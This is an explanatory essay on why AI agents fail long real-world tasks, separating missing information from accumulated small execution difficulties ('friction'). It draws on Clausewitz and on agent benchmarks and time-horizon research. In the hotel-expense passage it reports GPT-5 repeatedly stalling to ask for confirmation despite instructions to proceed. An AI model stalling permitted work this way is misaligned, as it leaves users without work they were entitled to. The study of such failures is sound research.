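# Why small accumulated difficulties in real environments defeat capable AI agents

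## What is friction, and where does an AI agent meet it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by clicking through a website, editing files or filling in forms in a company's accounting system. Agents often manage every step of a job when tested on the steps one at a time, but then fail to finish the job in a real office or on a live website.

An agent may fail because of missing information or because of friction, and the two call for different repairs. Missing information means that the agent lacks a fact, plan or standard it needs, and would succeed if given it. Friction means that the agent knows what to do but runs into one small difficulty after another in doing it, each of them minor alone. The term comes from military theory, but it helps to see first how an agent works and how researchers score one.

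### The loop and the software around it

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model reads the task and whatever it can see of the current situation, perhaps a screenshot or the text of a web page, then chooses an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model chooses again. One action together with its result is a step, and one complete attempt at a task is a run. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, says the agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step to judge its progress. The loop stops when the model declares the task finished or when it hits a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

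The model cannot click anything by itself. Software called the harness gives it tools (operations it can request, such as "press this button" or "run this command"), passes on the results and manages what it remembers. Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states.

Memory is the difficult part, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model does not see anything the harness leaves out of the window. Long tasks fill the window quickly. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 enter hotel expenses in Microsoft's business software, where each reply from the program contained a snapshot of the whole form. One reply took 500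 to 3,000 tokens, and the 15 to 30 exchanges of a complicated claim took 50,000 to 150,000 or more.

### Scores, and what an average hides

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Good ones check the state of the world afterwards and ignore the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the scorer checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

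Agent results are usually reported as a pass rate, the share of single runs that fully succeed. Britain's AI Security Institute reports most of its results this way, though its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that the average can hide important nuances. One of these is consistency. To measure it, *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged across tasks. It is stricter than the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and passes at least one of three about 98% of the time.

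To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes and compute

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain nothing but successes. With four runs and three successes there are six possible pairs, three of them clean, so pass^2 is 50%.

Pass^k is the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts, averaged across tasks, so two agents with the same pass rate can have different pass^k scores. Suppose an agent has a 75% pass rate on four tasks. If it always solves three of them and never solves the fourth, pass^k stays at 75% for any k, which suggests that the fourth task needs something the agent lacks. If it solves each task three times out of four, pass^3 drops to 42%. The agent has shown that it can do all four tasks, but something keeps going wrong along the way. Friction should produce roughly this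 second pattern, though the pattern is only a hint, since an agent can also sometimes guess a fact it lacks. Chances multiply similarly across the steps of a single run, so a small failure rate per step can become a large one per task.

### Clausewitz's traveller

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian soldier and theorist of war. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces Clausewitz's earliest known use of "friction" to a letter of September 1806, written less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. By the time Clausewitz died, friction had become a central theme of the unfinished book that his widow published as *On War*.

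In Book I, Chapter 7 of *On War*, Clausewitz writes, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He illustrates this with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night. The trip should be easy, because the high road is good and he is riding post-horses, which inns hired out so that travellers could swap tired mounts for fresh ones. But at the last station but one he finds no horses, or very bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and a dark night, and he is glad to reach the next station at all and find miserable lodgings there. The traveller knows the way, and he might have set out earlier if someone had warned him about the horses, but the station would still have had no good ones.

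Clausewitz also compares war, which he calls "movement in a resistant medium", to walking in water, where even a person's most natural movement becomes difficult. A good theorist is therefore like a swimming master who demonstrates strokes on dry land, where they look ridiculous to anyone who forgets about the water. Theorists who have never been in the water themselves teach only walking, which everybody can already do. For Clausewitz, friction is the one idea that broadly corresponds to what separates real war from war on paper. An army consists of individuals, even though it looks like a simple machine, and the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Friction occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few known points as in a machine, so chance can interfere anywhere. Fog can stop a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour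 one.

So far this fits agents rather well, but the preceding chapter, on information, complicates matters. There Clausewitz observes that most reports in war are false, and he names the difficulty of seeing things correctly as one of the greatest sources of friction. Two chapters later, he groups danger, physical exertion, information and friction proper into a single "general friction". Watts, who rebuilt the concept from the whole book, arrived at eight sources, including imperfect information and friction "in the narrow sense", the resistance within one's own forces.

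The distinction between missing information and friction is therefore sharper here than in Clausewitz. It is useful because the two problems need different fixes. A sentence of instruction can supply a missing fact but won't stop an agent from clicking slightly to the left of the button. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a customer record two years out of date, which is a false report in Clausewitz's sense. If the agent could have checked it against a newer file, the record counts as friction, because it only made the job longer and riskier. If nothing within reach could have corrected it, the agent was missing information.

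### Software and staircases

The software trainer Hillel Wayne, in *Software Friction*, applies the idea to programming, with everyday examples such as a supplier changing how its service works, a laptop going missing, or the office chat system going down for a day. He argues that friction compounds, so two setbacks are more than twice as bad as one, because a system that has already adapted to one problem has less room to adapt to the next. If that holds for agents, multiplying chances as if they were independent will understate the trouble. Wayne also argues that fixing one source of friction can create another, as when an upgrade that closes a security hole breaks something else. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, makes a similar argument about warfare, where new sensors, networks and autonomous systems seem to reduce some kinds of friction while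 amplifying others.

John Salvatier's 2017 essay *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* takes its example from carpentry. Basement stairs consist of two long boards, some steps and some brackets. But the boards have warped since the mill cut them, so a correctly calculated angle comes out wrong. The screws go in slightly crooked and pull the brackets out of line. Drilling guide holes first would have prevented this, but now the brackets have to move an inch because a new screw will follow the old hole. Salvatier argues that such details are nearly invisible until someone notices them and then seem too obvious to mention, which may explain why written instructions so rarely include them.

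His staircase example involves both causes. A beginner is missing information, such as the fact that lumber warps. An experienced carpenter knows this but still has to sort through the boards, drill every hole and hold every bracket straight.

### Three places where friction arises

Some friction comes from the agent's environment, such as a login that expires halfway through the job, a slow page or an out-of-date record. A human employee would meet all of these too. *BrowserArena* (2025) grouped people's comments on agents working on live websites and picked out three failure modes for closer study. Two of them were captchas (the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out) and pop-up banners. Falltide's *Friction, or, Why AI Will Not Replace White-Collar Jobs* describes corporate systems as a patchwork that employees hold together by knowing its quirks. That description still holds, though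 the essay's forecast has aged badly because it assumed models that summarise a text or draw a picture on request and leave the connecting work to people.

An agent can meet friction **in the interface**, which is everything between the model and the world, including the harness. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a frequent failure is that the agent correctly identifies the "Save" button but clicks the wrong spot. Two cases in *OpenCUA* (2025) show how this differs from ignorance. One agent fails a spreadsheet task because it does not know the VLOOKUP function. Another, which has to make the 2 in "H2O" a subscript, often drags the mouse across too many characters. Misreading the screen is also interface friction. In a case from *EntWorld* (2026), an agent working in business software could have finished after its fifth action, but it misread the page, carried on and gave a wrong answer.

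The interface can greatly affect an agent's performance. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual screenshots and mouse clicks with a harness in which the model types commands into a terminal. With this change, GPT-5.4's score rose from 83.4% to 88.1% on 300 fairly short web tasks and from 33.5% to 77.5% on 200 long ones. The gain was much larger on the long tasks, as one would expect if small difficulties add up. However, the new harness also gave the model files in which to keep notes, so the gains may not come only from replacing clicking with typing.

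Some friction comes from **the agent itself**, without any external obstacle. An agent can lose track of a request the user made 200 steps earlier. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a simulated office, a colleague suggested that the agent talk to a particular person next, but the agent declared the task complete without contacting her.

Many real failures involve more than one of these. In the same simulated office, a file-sharing site had a welcome pop-up, which was part of the world. An agent that read pages only as text got stuck behind it, while one that viewed the page as an image had less trouble, so the interface was also at fault.

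### One expense claim, followed through

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) includes an ordinary office task in which the agent has to reconcile receipts and claim travel expenses through an old reimbursement portal. A guideline document lists the account codes and upload rules. Receipts and e-tickets are in the email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the employee's details are in an earlier report.

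The agent reads the guideline first, so it has the rules, but it may drop one before the last upload, which is friction in the agent. Next it must find the right amounts in cluttered receipts and match them to the bank charges. It then works through the portal's forms and upload buttons, where most of the interface friction lies. While it is filling in the forms, a new email arrives and changes the claim. This is friction in the world, and an agent that checked the inbox only at the start will miss it. Finally, the documents contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. The agent lacks the information it needs but can ask for it. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents commonly guess instead, which is a separate mistake.

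The benchmark has 108 tasks on this scale, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. In figures that Lu and colleagues gathered in October, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, completed 31.4% and earned 68.3% of the partial credit. Agents get much of each job right and then fail to finish it. These scores cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to friction, because the tasks deliberately hide some facts.

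Lodha and colleagues come closer to isolating friction with their hotel expense claims, because they gave the agent almost everything it needed: every item and amount, the list of permitted categories and step-by-step instructions. One receipt, for $333.05, has five lines, two of them labelled "Hotel Tax", at $6.82 and $10.23. The claim counts as complete only when the unallocated amount is exactly zero. If the agent sees a hotel tax already entered and skips the second, it leaves $10.23 unallocated and the whole claim fails.

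GPT-5 completed 8% of these claims when it worked alone, largely because it kept pausing to ask for confirmation that nobody was there to give, despite instructions to carry on. With a second model playing the user and the full history in the context window, it completed 71%. In 34 of the 73 remaining failures, the agent had acted on an old snapshot of the form. It skipped or duplicated a repeated item in 12, stopped early in 9, and had trouble with the tools or the form in 6. In another 4, the final amounts did not add up.

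Much of the friction behind the old-snapshot failures was in the interface rather than the model. When the researchers changed only what the harness kept in the window, those failures fell from 34 to 6. The last 8 failures were wrong categories, which are harder to attribute to one or the other. The software offers both "Room tax" and "Non-Room tax", and an agent that picks the wrong one may have made a careless mistake or may never have had a clear enough rule for telling them apart.

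## How can missing information be told apart from difficulty in execution?

The most direct test is to give the agent the fact, plan or standard it seems to lack, then run the task again to see whether it succeeds. If it still fails, the tester needs to check that it can do each step separately, because an agent that cannot read a spreadsheet at all lacks an ability, which is a different problem from accumulated small difficulties. The failure is one of execution only when the agent has the information, can do every step and still fails the task.

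### Supplying the facts

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, ran this test on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The agent receives a short request and a set of records that are slightly out of date. A simulated person knows what has changed and answers specific questions. The researchers modelled this person's replies on sessions with 19 human participants. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return to the depot, but today it has to be back by 10:00. An agent that never asks may plan a route that gets it back too late.

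Four leading models produced unworkable first plans on 58% to 98% of the tasks when they had to ask for such facts, and on 5% to 28% when the opening message contained every fact. Most of the failures were therefore due to missing information, and the rest came from mistakes in turning known facts into a plan.

An agent can lack a fact without being any worse off for it, so Tang and colleagues also calculated which facts mattered. They gave each plan a loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The value of knowing a fact *h* is then its regret,

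$$\Delta_h = \min_{x}\,\max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\},$$

where *x* is a plan, *ℓ* is its loss, *θ* is the problem without the fact and *θ_h* is the problem with it. In words, it is the loss that the safest plan can still incur when the planner does not know whether *h* is true. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero. In a task about blending ingredients for sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so its regret is zero once the other facts are known. The true price of maltose changes the recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

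The researchers paired facts that mattered with similar-sounding ones that did not, such as a new return time for vehicle 2 that doesn't change the best route. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the others, so although they asked questions, they showed little ability to tell which answers would change the plan.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) varied who held the facts and kept the tasks the same. In two versions the knowledge was in one place, and agents failed 36 and 56 of 216 attempts. In a third, the knowledge was spread among various people, and failures rose to 118. The type of failure also changed. When the knowledge was in one place, agents most often failed by acting wrongly after recording the facts they needed, which accounted for 23 of the 36 failures in the first version. When it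 was spread among people, the agent usually approached the right person but did not get the fact.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each coding or database task and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated colleague. With all the details supplied, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks at least once in three tries. When they had to decide when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

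However, the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without help and that at least one model passed nearly 90% of the time with full information, which guaranteed a wide gap between the two conditions. Tang and colleagues also withheld facts on purpose, so neither experiment can show what share of failures in an ordinary office comes from missing information.

### Execution with nothing left to know

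The opposite experiment is to remove every gap in the agent's knowledge and see whether failures remain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, execution as carrying out those steps, and knowledge as information about the types of step and how to combine them.

They then designed a task that needs only execution. The model sees a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. A running total starts at zero. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and replies with the result:

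$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t],$$

where *S_t* is the total after turn *t* and *D[k_t]* is the dictionary's number for that turn's word. If the first three words are worth 12, −40 and 7, the correct replies are 12, −28 and −21. The dictionary stays in view throughout, so the model does not have to remember it, and the incoming words serve as the plan.

The researchers tested two families of openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. All the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

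Every model except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the share of runs still free of errors then fell quickly. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, it dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Badly formatted answers were not the main cause. Models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

Small error rates compound over many turns, and the models also made more mistakes when the text they read contained their own earlier errors, an effect called self-conditioning. The difficulty of each turn also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same sizes of Qwen3 on a counter that only went up by one, and the models kept count where they had failed to keep a running sum.

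Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first step. The task didn't depend on storing more knowledge, which is often given as the benefit of size, so the larger models must have been more reliable at doing something all the models knew how to do.

The 15-turn figure is out of date, and reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, exceeded it in the same paper. Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, xAI's Grok 4 384 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered directly managed six at most. The two versions are not strictly comparable, because a model that has the whole list does not need to update a total turn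 by turn. These are also 2025 models, and an agent with a programming tool can now compute the whole sum with a few lines of code.

The result still shows that execution can fail by itself. It doesn't show how often this happens in real work, where an agent has many more possible actions but can also notice and correct its mistakes. The scoring gave no credit for corrections. Agents that do have tools can also fail in a similar way. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent had to total values that had arrived over a long job. When it could see every value but had no stored subtotals, it succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, and the failures were errors in the final arithmetic.

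### ShellBench and the dinner recommendation

Everyday errands involve both missing information and difficulty in execution. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks, built from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The requests have a median length of 43 words and come with a median of 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages. Some files are out of date, and some are phishing emails.

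Ten tasks have automatic tests. For the other 90, a language model checks the work against written criteria. Of the 721 criteria, 340 concern whether the work is right and 381 concern whether the agent avoided a harmful or forbidden step. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

The November 2026 edition covered 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 runs, and a December revision expanded this to 19 models and 84,600 runs. The top three averages were the same in both: 62.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 61.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in at least one of three runs 75.1% of the time, but in all three only 48.8%.

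If GPT-6 Astra had the same independent 62.5% chance of passing every task, those two figures would have been about 95% and 24%. The real ones are much closer together, so the model must reliably pass some tasks and reliably fail others. On roughly a quarter of the tasks, it passed in some runs and failed in others even though the files were identical in all three, as we would expect from friction. Some of this variation may come from the judging model, which agreed with human graders on about 90% of a sample of individual criteria. The quarter that GPT-6 Astra never passed is harder to interpret, because either a missing fact or a fixed bad habit would produce the same failure every time.

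Comparing harnesses provides another clue. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, with the same requests and files. The harnesses' built-in instructions differ and might convey a standard or two, but the facts of each task did not change.

One task is to choose a restaurant for Zainab and three friends that evening, using a folder of 180 files. A web page saved in May lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private party. The table Zainab saw at Baan Thai is at a different branch. One friend cannot eat shellfish, another cannot eat sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. The correct choice is Kesar Kitchen. It has confirmed a booking that covers both allergies, and it accepts a voucher that keeps the bill near the group's usual spend.

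*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that agents were very good at the difficult part of the task, choosing the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs. Only 152 runs met every requirement, and 331 failed solely because the note did not name the files behind the decision. The December revision reports similar results. Agents chose correctly in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed, and 518 failed solely because the note did not name the files.

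The request asked the agents for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call", so this is not a clear case of missing information. But the agents could not see the grader's list, which requires five records: the group chat, Zainab's travel calendar, the receipts that show the usual spend, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. A sensible person might decide that the booking settles the time and the voucher settles the price, and name only those two. In a run that the paper reproduces, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the five.

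Some of these failures are therefore probably careless omissions, and others come from a standard that the request stated only in part. The published counts can't be used to separate the two because they don't include which files each agent opened. Rerunning the task with an added sentence asking for every record that supports the time or the price would help distinguish the two. The distinction matters beyond this dinner task because 77 of the 100 tasks have at least one criterion about naming sources.

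### The case for missing context

In another ShellBench task, 646 of 846 runs failed a criterion requiring the plan to cover a child's school pickup. Someone who had worked for that family for a month would probably have known about the pickup already. According to one influential view, most agent failures are of this kind, and agents fall short at work because they never learn what an employee learns on the job.

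In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning from their work after training. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce the show. The tasks were short and self-contained, such as tidying a transcript or choosing clips to post, and the models were "5/10 at them". Patel argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. The show's human editors became very good by noticing many small things for themselves. A model can learn Patel's taste within a session, and its suggestions improve once it has seen a paragraph rewritten, but it loses all of this when the session ends.

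Writing everything down may not solve this. Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of notes about what went wrong. Even very good notes would not teach a student to play. Patel also describes a coding agent that compressed a long session into a summary and then undid an improvement the two of them had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

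Missing information is a serious rival to friction as an explanation, because it accounts for much of the same evidence. If agents fail because they lack information, they would do well on self-contained tests, where the instructions hold everything they need, and badly in offices, where much of it is in people's heads. Employees also face expired logins and confusing forms, but they usually finish the job anyway, perhaps because they have learned their way around. Supplying the missing information to see whether an agent then succeeds is an imperfect test. If some knowledge cannot be put into words, the agent may keep failing after reading full instructions, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it had everything it needed.

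The best supporting measurements come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR took real problems from one of its own code repositories and timed both the repository's maintainers, who knew the code, and skilled outside contractors, who didn't. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem, a script that crashed when it tried to save a chart, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

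Kwa and colleagues define context as knowledge that experienced employees use to complete a task, but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. A maintainer might guess the cause of a bug from similar bugs in the past, or know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The AI agents performed like capable newcomers, doing worse than the maintainers' times would predict but about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

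This is suggestive, but the contractors attempted only four of the problems, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) all date from 2024. Three of the contractors' four solutions were good enough to use, so much of the missing context must have been recoverable from the code, though this took an extra hour or so. A newcomer needs many additional steps to find what a maintainer remembers, and any of them can go wrong. Lack of context can therefore create friction, and comparing completion times cannot separate the two.

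The simplest problem, writing short comments in ten files, shows how hard it is to tell missing information from difficulty in execution. Maintainers needed less than five minutes and a contractor needed 93, while the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. The models may not have understood what the files were for, or they may have understood but made a mistake in at least one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is less pessimistic than Patel. In his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he writes that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, "that's it, it's done". If that is typical, an employer needs to supply much of the context only once, and the agent does not have to learn it on its own.

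Missing context cannot be the whole explanation. It does not explain why some models lose a running total even when given the dictionary, or why GPT-5 got hotel expense claims wrong when it had every amount and rule. But those are narrow tasks, chosen or designed to leave the model little to find out. In jobs that depend on getting to know a firm and its people over months, Patel's explanation may well account for more of the failures than friction does.

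### Failures that fit neither class

Learning the saxophone doesn't fit either explanation neatly. A beginner with a fingering chart knows which keys to press but still can't play without practice. The missing skill is more than a fact someone could supply, and lacking it is more than a series of small obstacles. AI companies give their models practice by training them on simulated browsers and spreadsheets. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats this training as a symptom of the problem, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

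A second group of failures is hard to classify because the agent could have looked up the missing fact but didn't. Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which the instructions mentioned a file explaining how to use a piece of software. The agents typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. This failure is friction, as with the outdated customer record, because the agents could have found the right command themselves. By that test, though, it would count as missing information, since supplying the command would have prevented the error. The agents judged poorly when to look something up or ask, which is common even when asking is easy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing details in the database tasks that Trinh and colleagues set, and only 35% in the coding tasks.

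*ACCORD* (2026) calls these failures "incomplete" and distinguishes them from "overlooked" ones, in which the fact was already in the agent's context window but the agent did not use it. If a tester running the supply test repeats an overlooked fact just before the agent needs it, the failure may vanish, and the agent will seem to have been missing information when it only needed a reminder. The tester therefore has to check what was in the window before adding anything.

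Other people can also cause difficulties by giving incomplete answers. Tang and colleagues compared their human participants with an ordinary language model playing the same part. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, the humans' replies left out the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for the language model's replies. An agent that asks a reasonable question and gets only part of the answer is still missing information, but having to ask again, perhaps more than once, is also one of the small difficulties that make up friction.

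## How do small failure rates add up over a long task?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others, the agent finishes a job of *n* steps with probability

$$P = p^n,$$

where *p* is the chance of getting a single step right. For two steps this is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For 100 steps it is 37%.

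Solving for *n* gives the length of job that the agent can finish at a chosen success rate *s*:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of success at each step, its chance of finishing the task falls to 50% at 69 steps. With a 99.9% chance at each step, it falls to 50% at 693 steps.

| Success per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
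| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha and colleagues point out that small improvements per step also compound, although people usually cite this arithmetic as a reason for pessimism about agents. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% per step would barely show up on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of job the agent can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138. The right-hand column is less encouraging, because an employer who wants a 100-step job done correctly 99 times in 100 needs an agent that fails about once in 10,000 steps.

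The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopted both assumptions only for illustration. In their running-total experiment, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, so the formula overestimated the chance of success. It can also underestimate that chance, because real agents correct some of their mistakes.

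### Catching mistakes

If an agent makes a mistake on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those mistakes before they do any harm, the chance of finishing becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs none completes a 100-step job 13% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it completes the job 82% of the time, as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

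Measured agents have recovered from errors less often than that. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered without help from 725 of them, or 52%. At that rate, the agent in the example would finish 38% of its 100-step jobs. Agents working on desktop tasks recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (55%), while a web agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 recovered from 66 of 201 (33%). Newer models have since replaced all those in the study, so the recovery rate may be higher now.

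The formula ignores the time that recovery takes. In one run that Duan and colleagues describe, an agent searching for flights on Delta's website clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then typed "SEA" there at step 4. It noticed the mistake at step 5 and was back on Delta's site at step 8. Each extra step was another chance to go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Some mistakes, such as sending an email that shouldn't have gone out, can't be repaired. Voting between several attempts can also reduce the number of harmful errors, though it too requires extra work.

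### Measuring a task by human time

Steps are easy to count when the task is keeping a running total, but harder to count in most real work, where one agent might write a program in a single action and another might take fifty. METR therefore measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks it should complete successfully half the time.

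Kwa and colleagues' original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. When it has no usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the enlarged suite relies on such estimates. Each agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study, and each attempt either passes or fails.

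The next step is to fit a curve to the results for each agent:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks come in families of up to 20 similar ones, so METR reduces the weight of each task in a large family.

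The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this ratio, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models they tested.

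A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only on some attempts. The tasks with mixed results are the ones that most resemble friction.

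The measurements are also imprecise. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The shape of the curve is another problem, because only two numbers describe an agent's results on everything from three-second questions to day-long projects. In a separate note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record was strictly better than the real one. A few failures on very easy tasks in the real record had flattened the whole curve, which lengthened the horizon.

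Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, doubled about every seven months. METR has more confidence in this trend than in the figure for any one model. It now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are also tidier than most real work.

### Toby Ord's half-life

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, but it doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. If an agent can do an eight-hour task, one might expect it to manage a 16-hour task by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row.

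Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer, borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that nothing has failed so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute that a human would need. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

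$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where *S(t)* is the chance of completing a task of length *t* and *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which is now a half-life. This is *p^n* again, with human minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a little over a 1% chance of failing in each of those minutes.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also gives the horizon at any success rate as a fixed fraction of the half-life:

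- At 80% reliability, the horizon is about a third as long as at 50%.
- At 90%, it is about a seventh as long.
- At 99%, it is about a seventieth as long.

An agent with a one-hour half-life could therefore be trusted at the 99% level only with tasks that take a person 52 seconds.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal statistical comparison. A plausible explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, the agent has to get every one right, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Friction would produce a similar pattern, because problems would arise at a steady rate and no single obstacle would cause most failures.

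Human results fit a constant hazard rate less well. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate therefore predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at repairing their mistakes. Ord noted that the difference may also arise because the data combined people of different ability.

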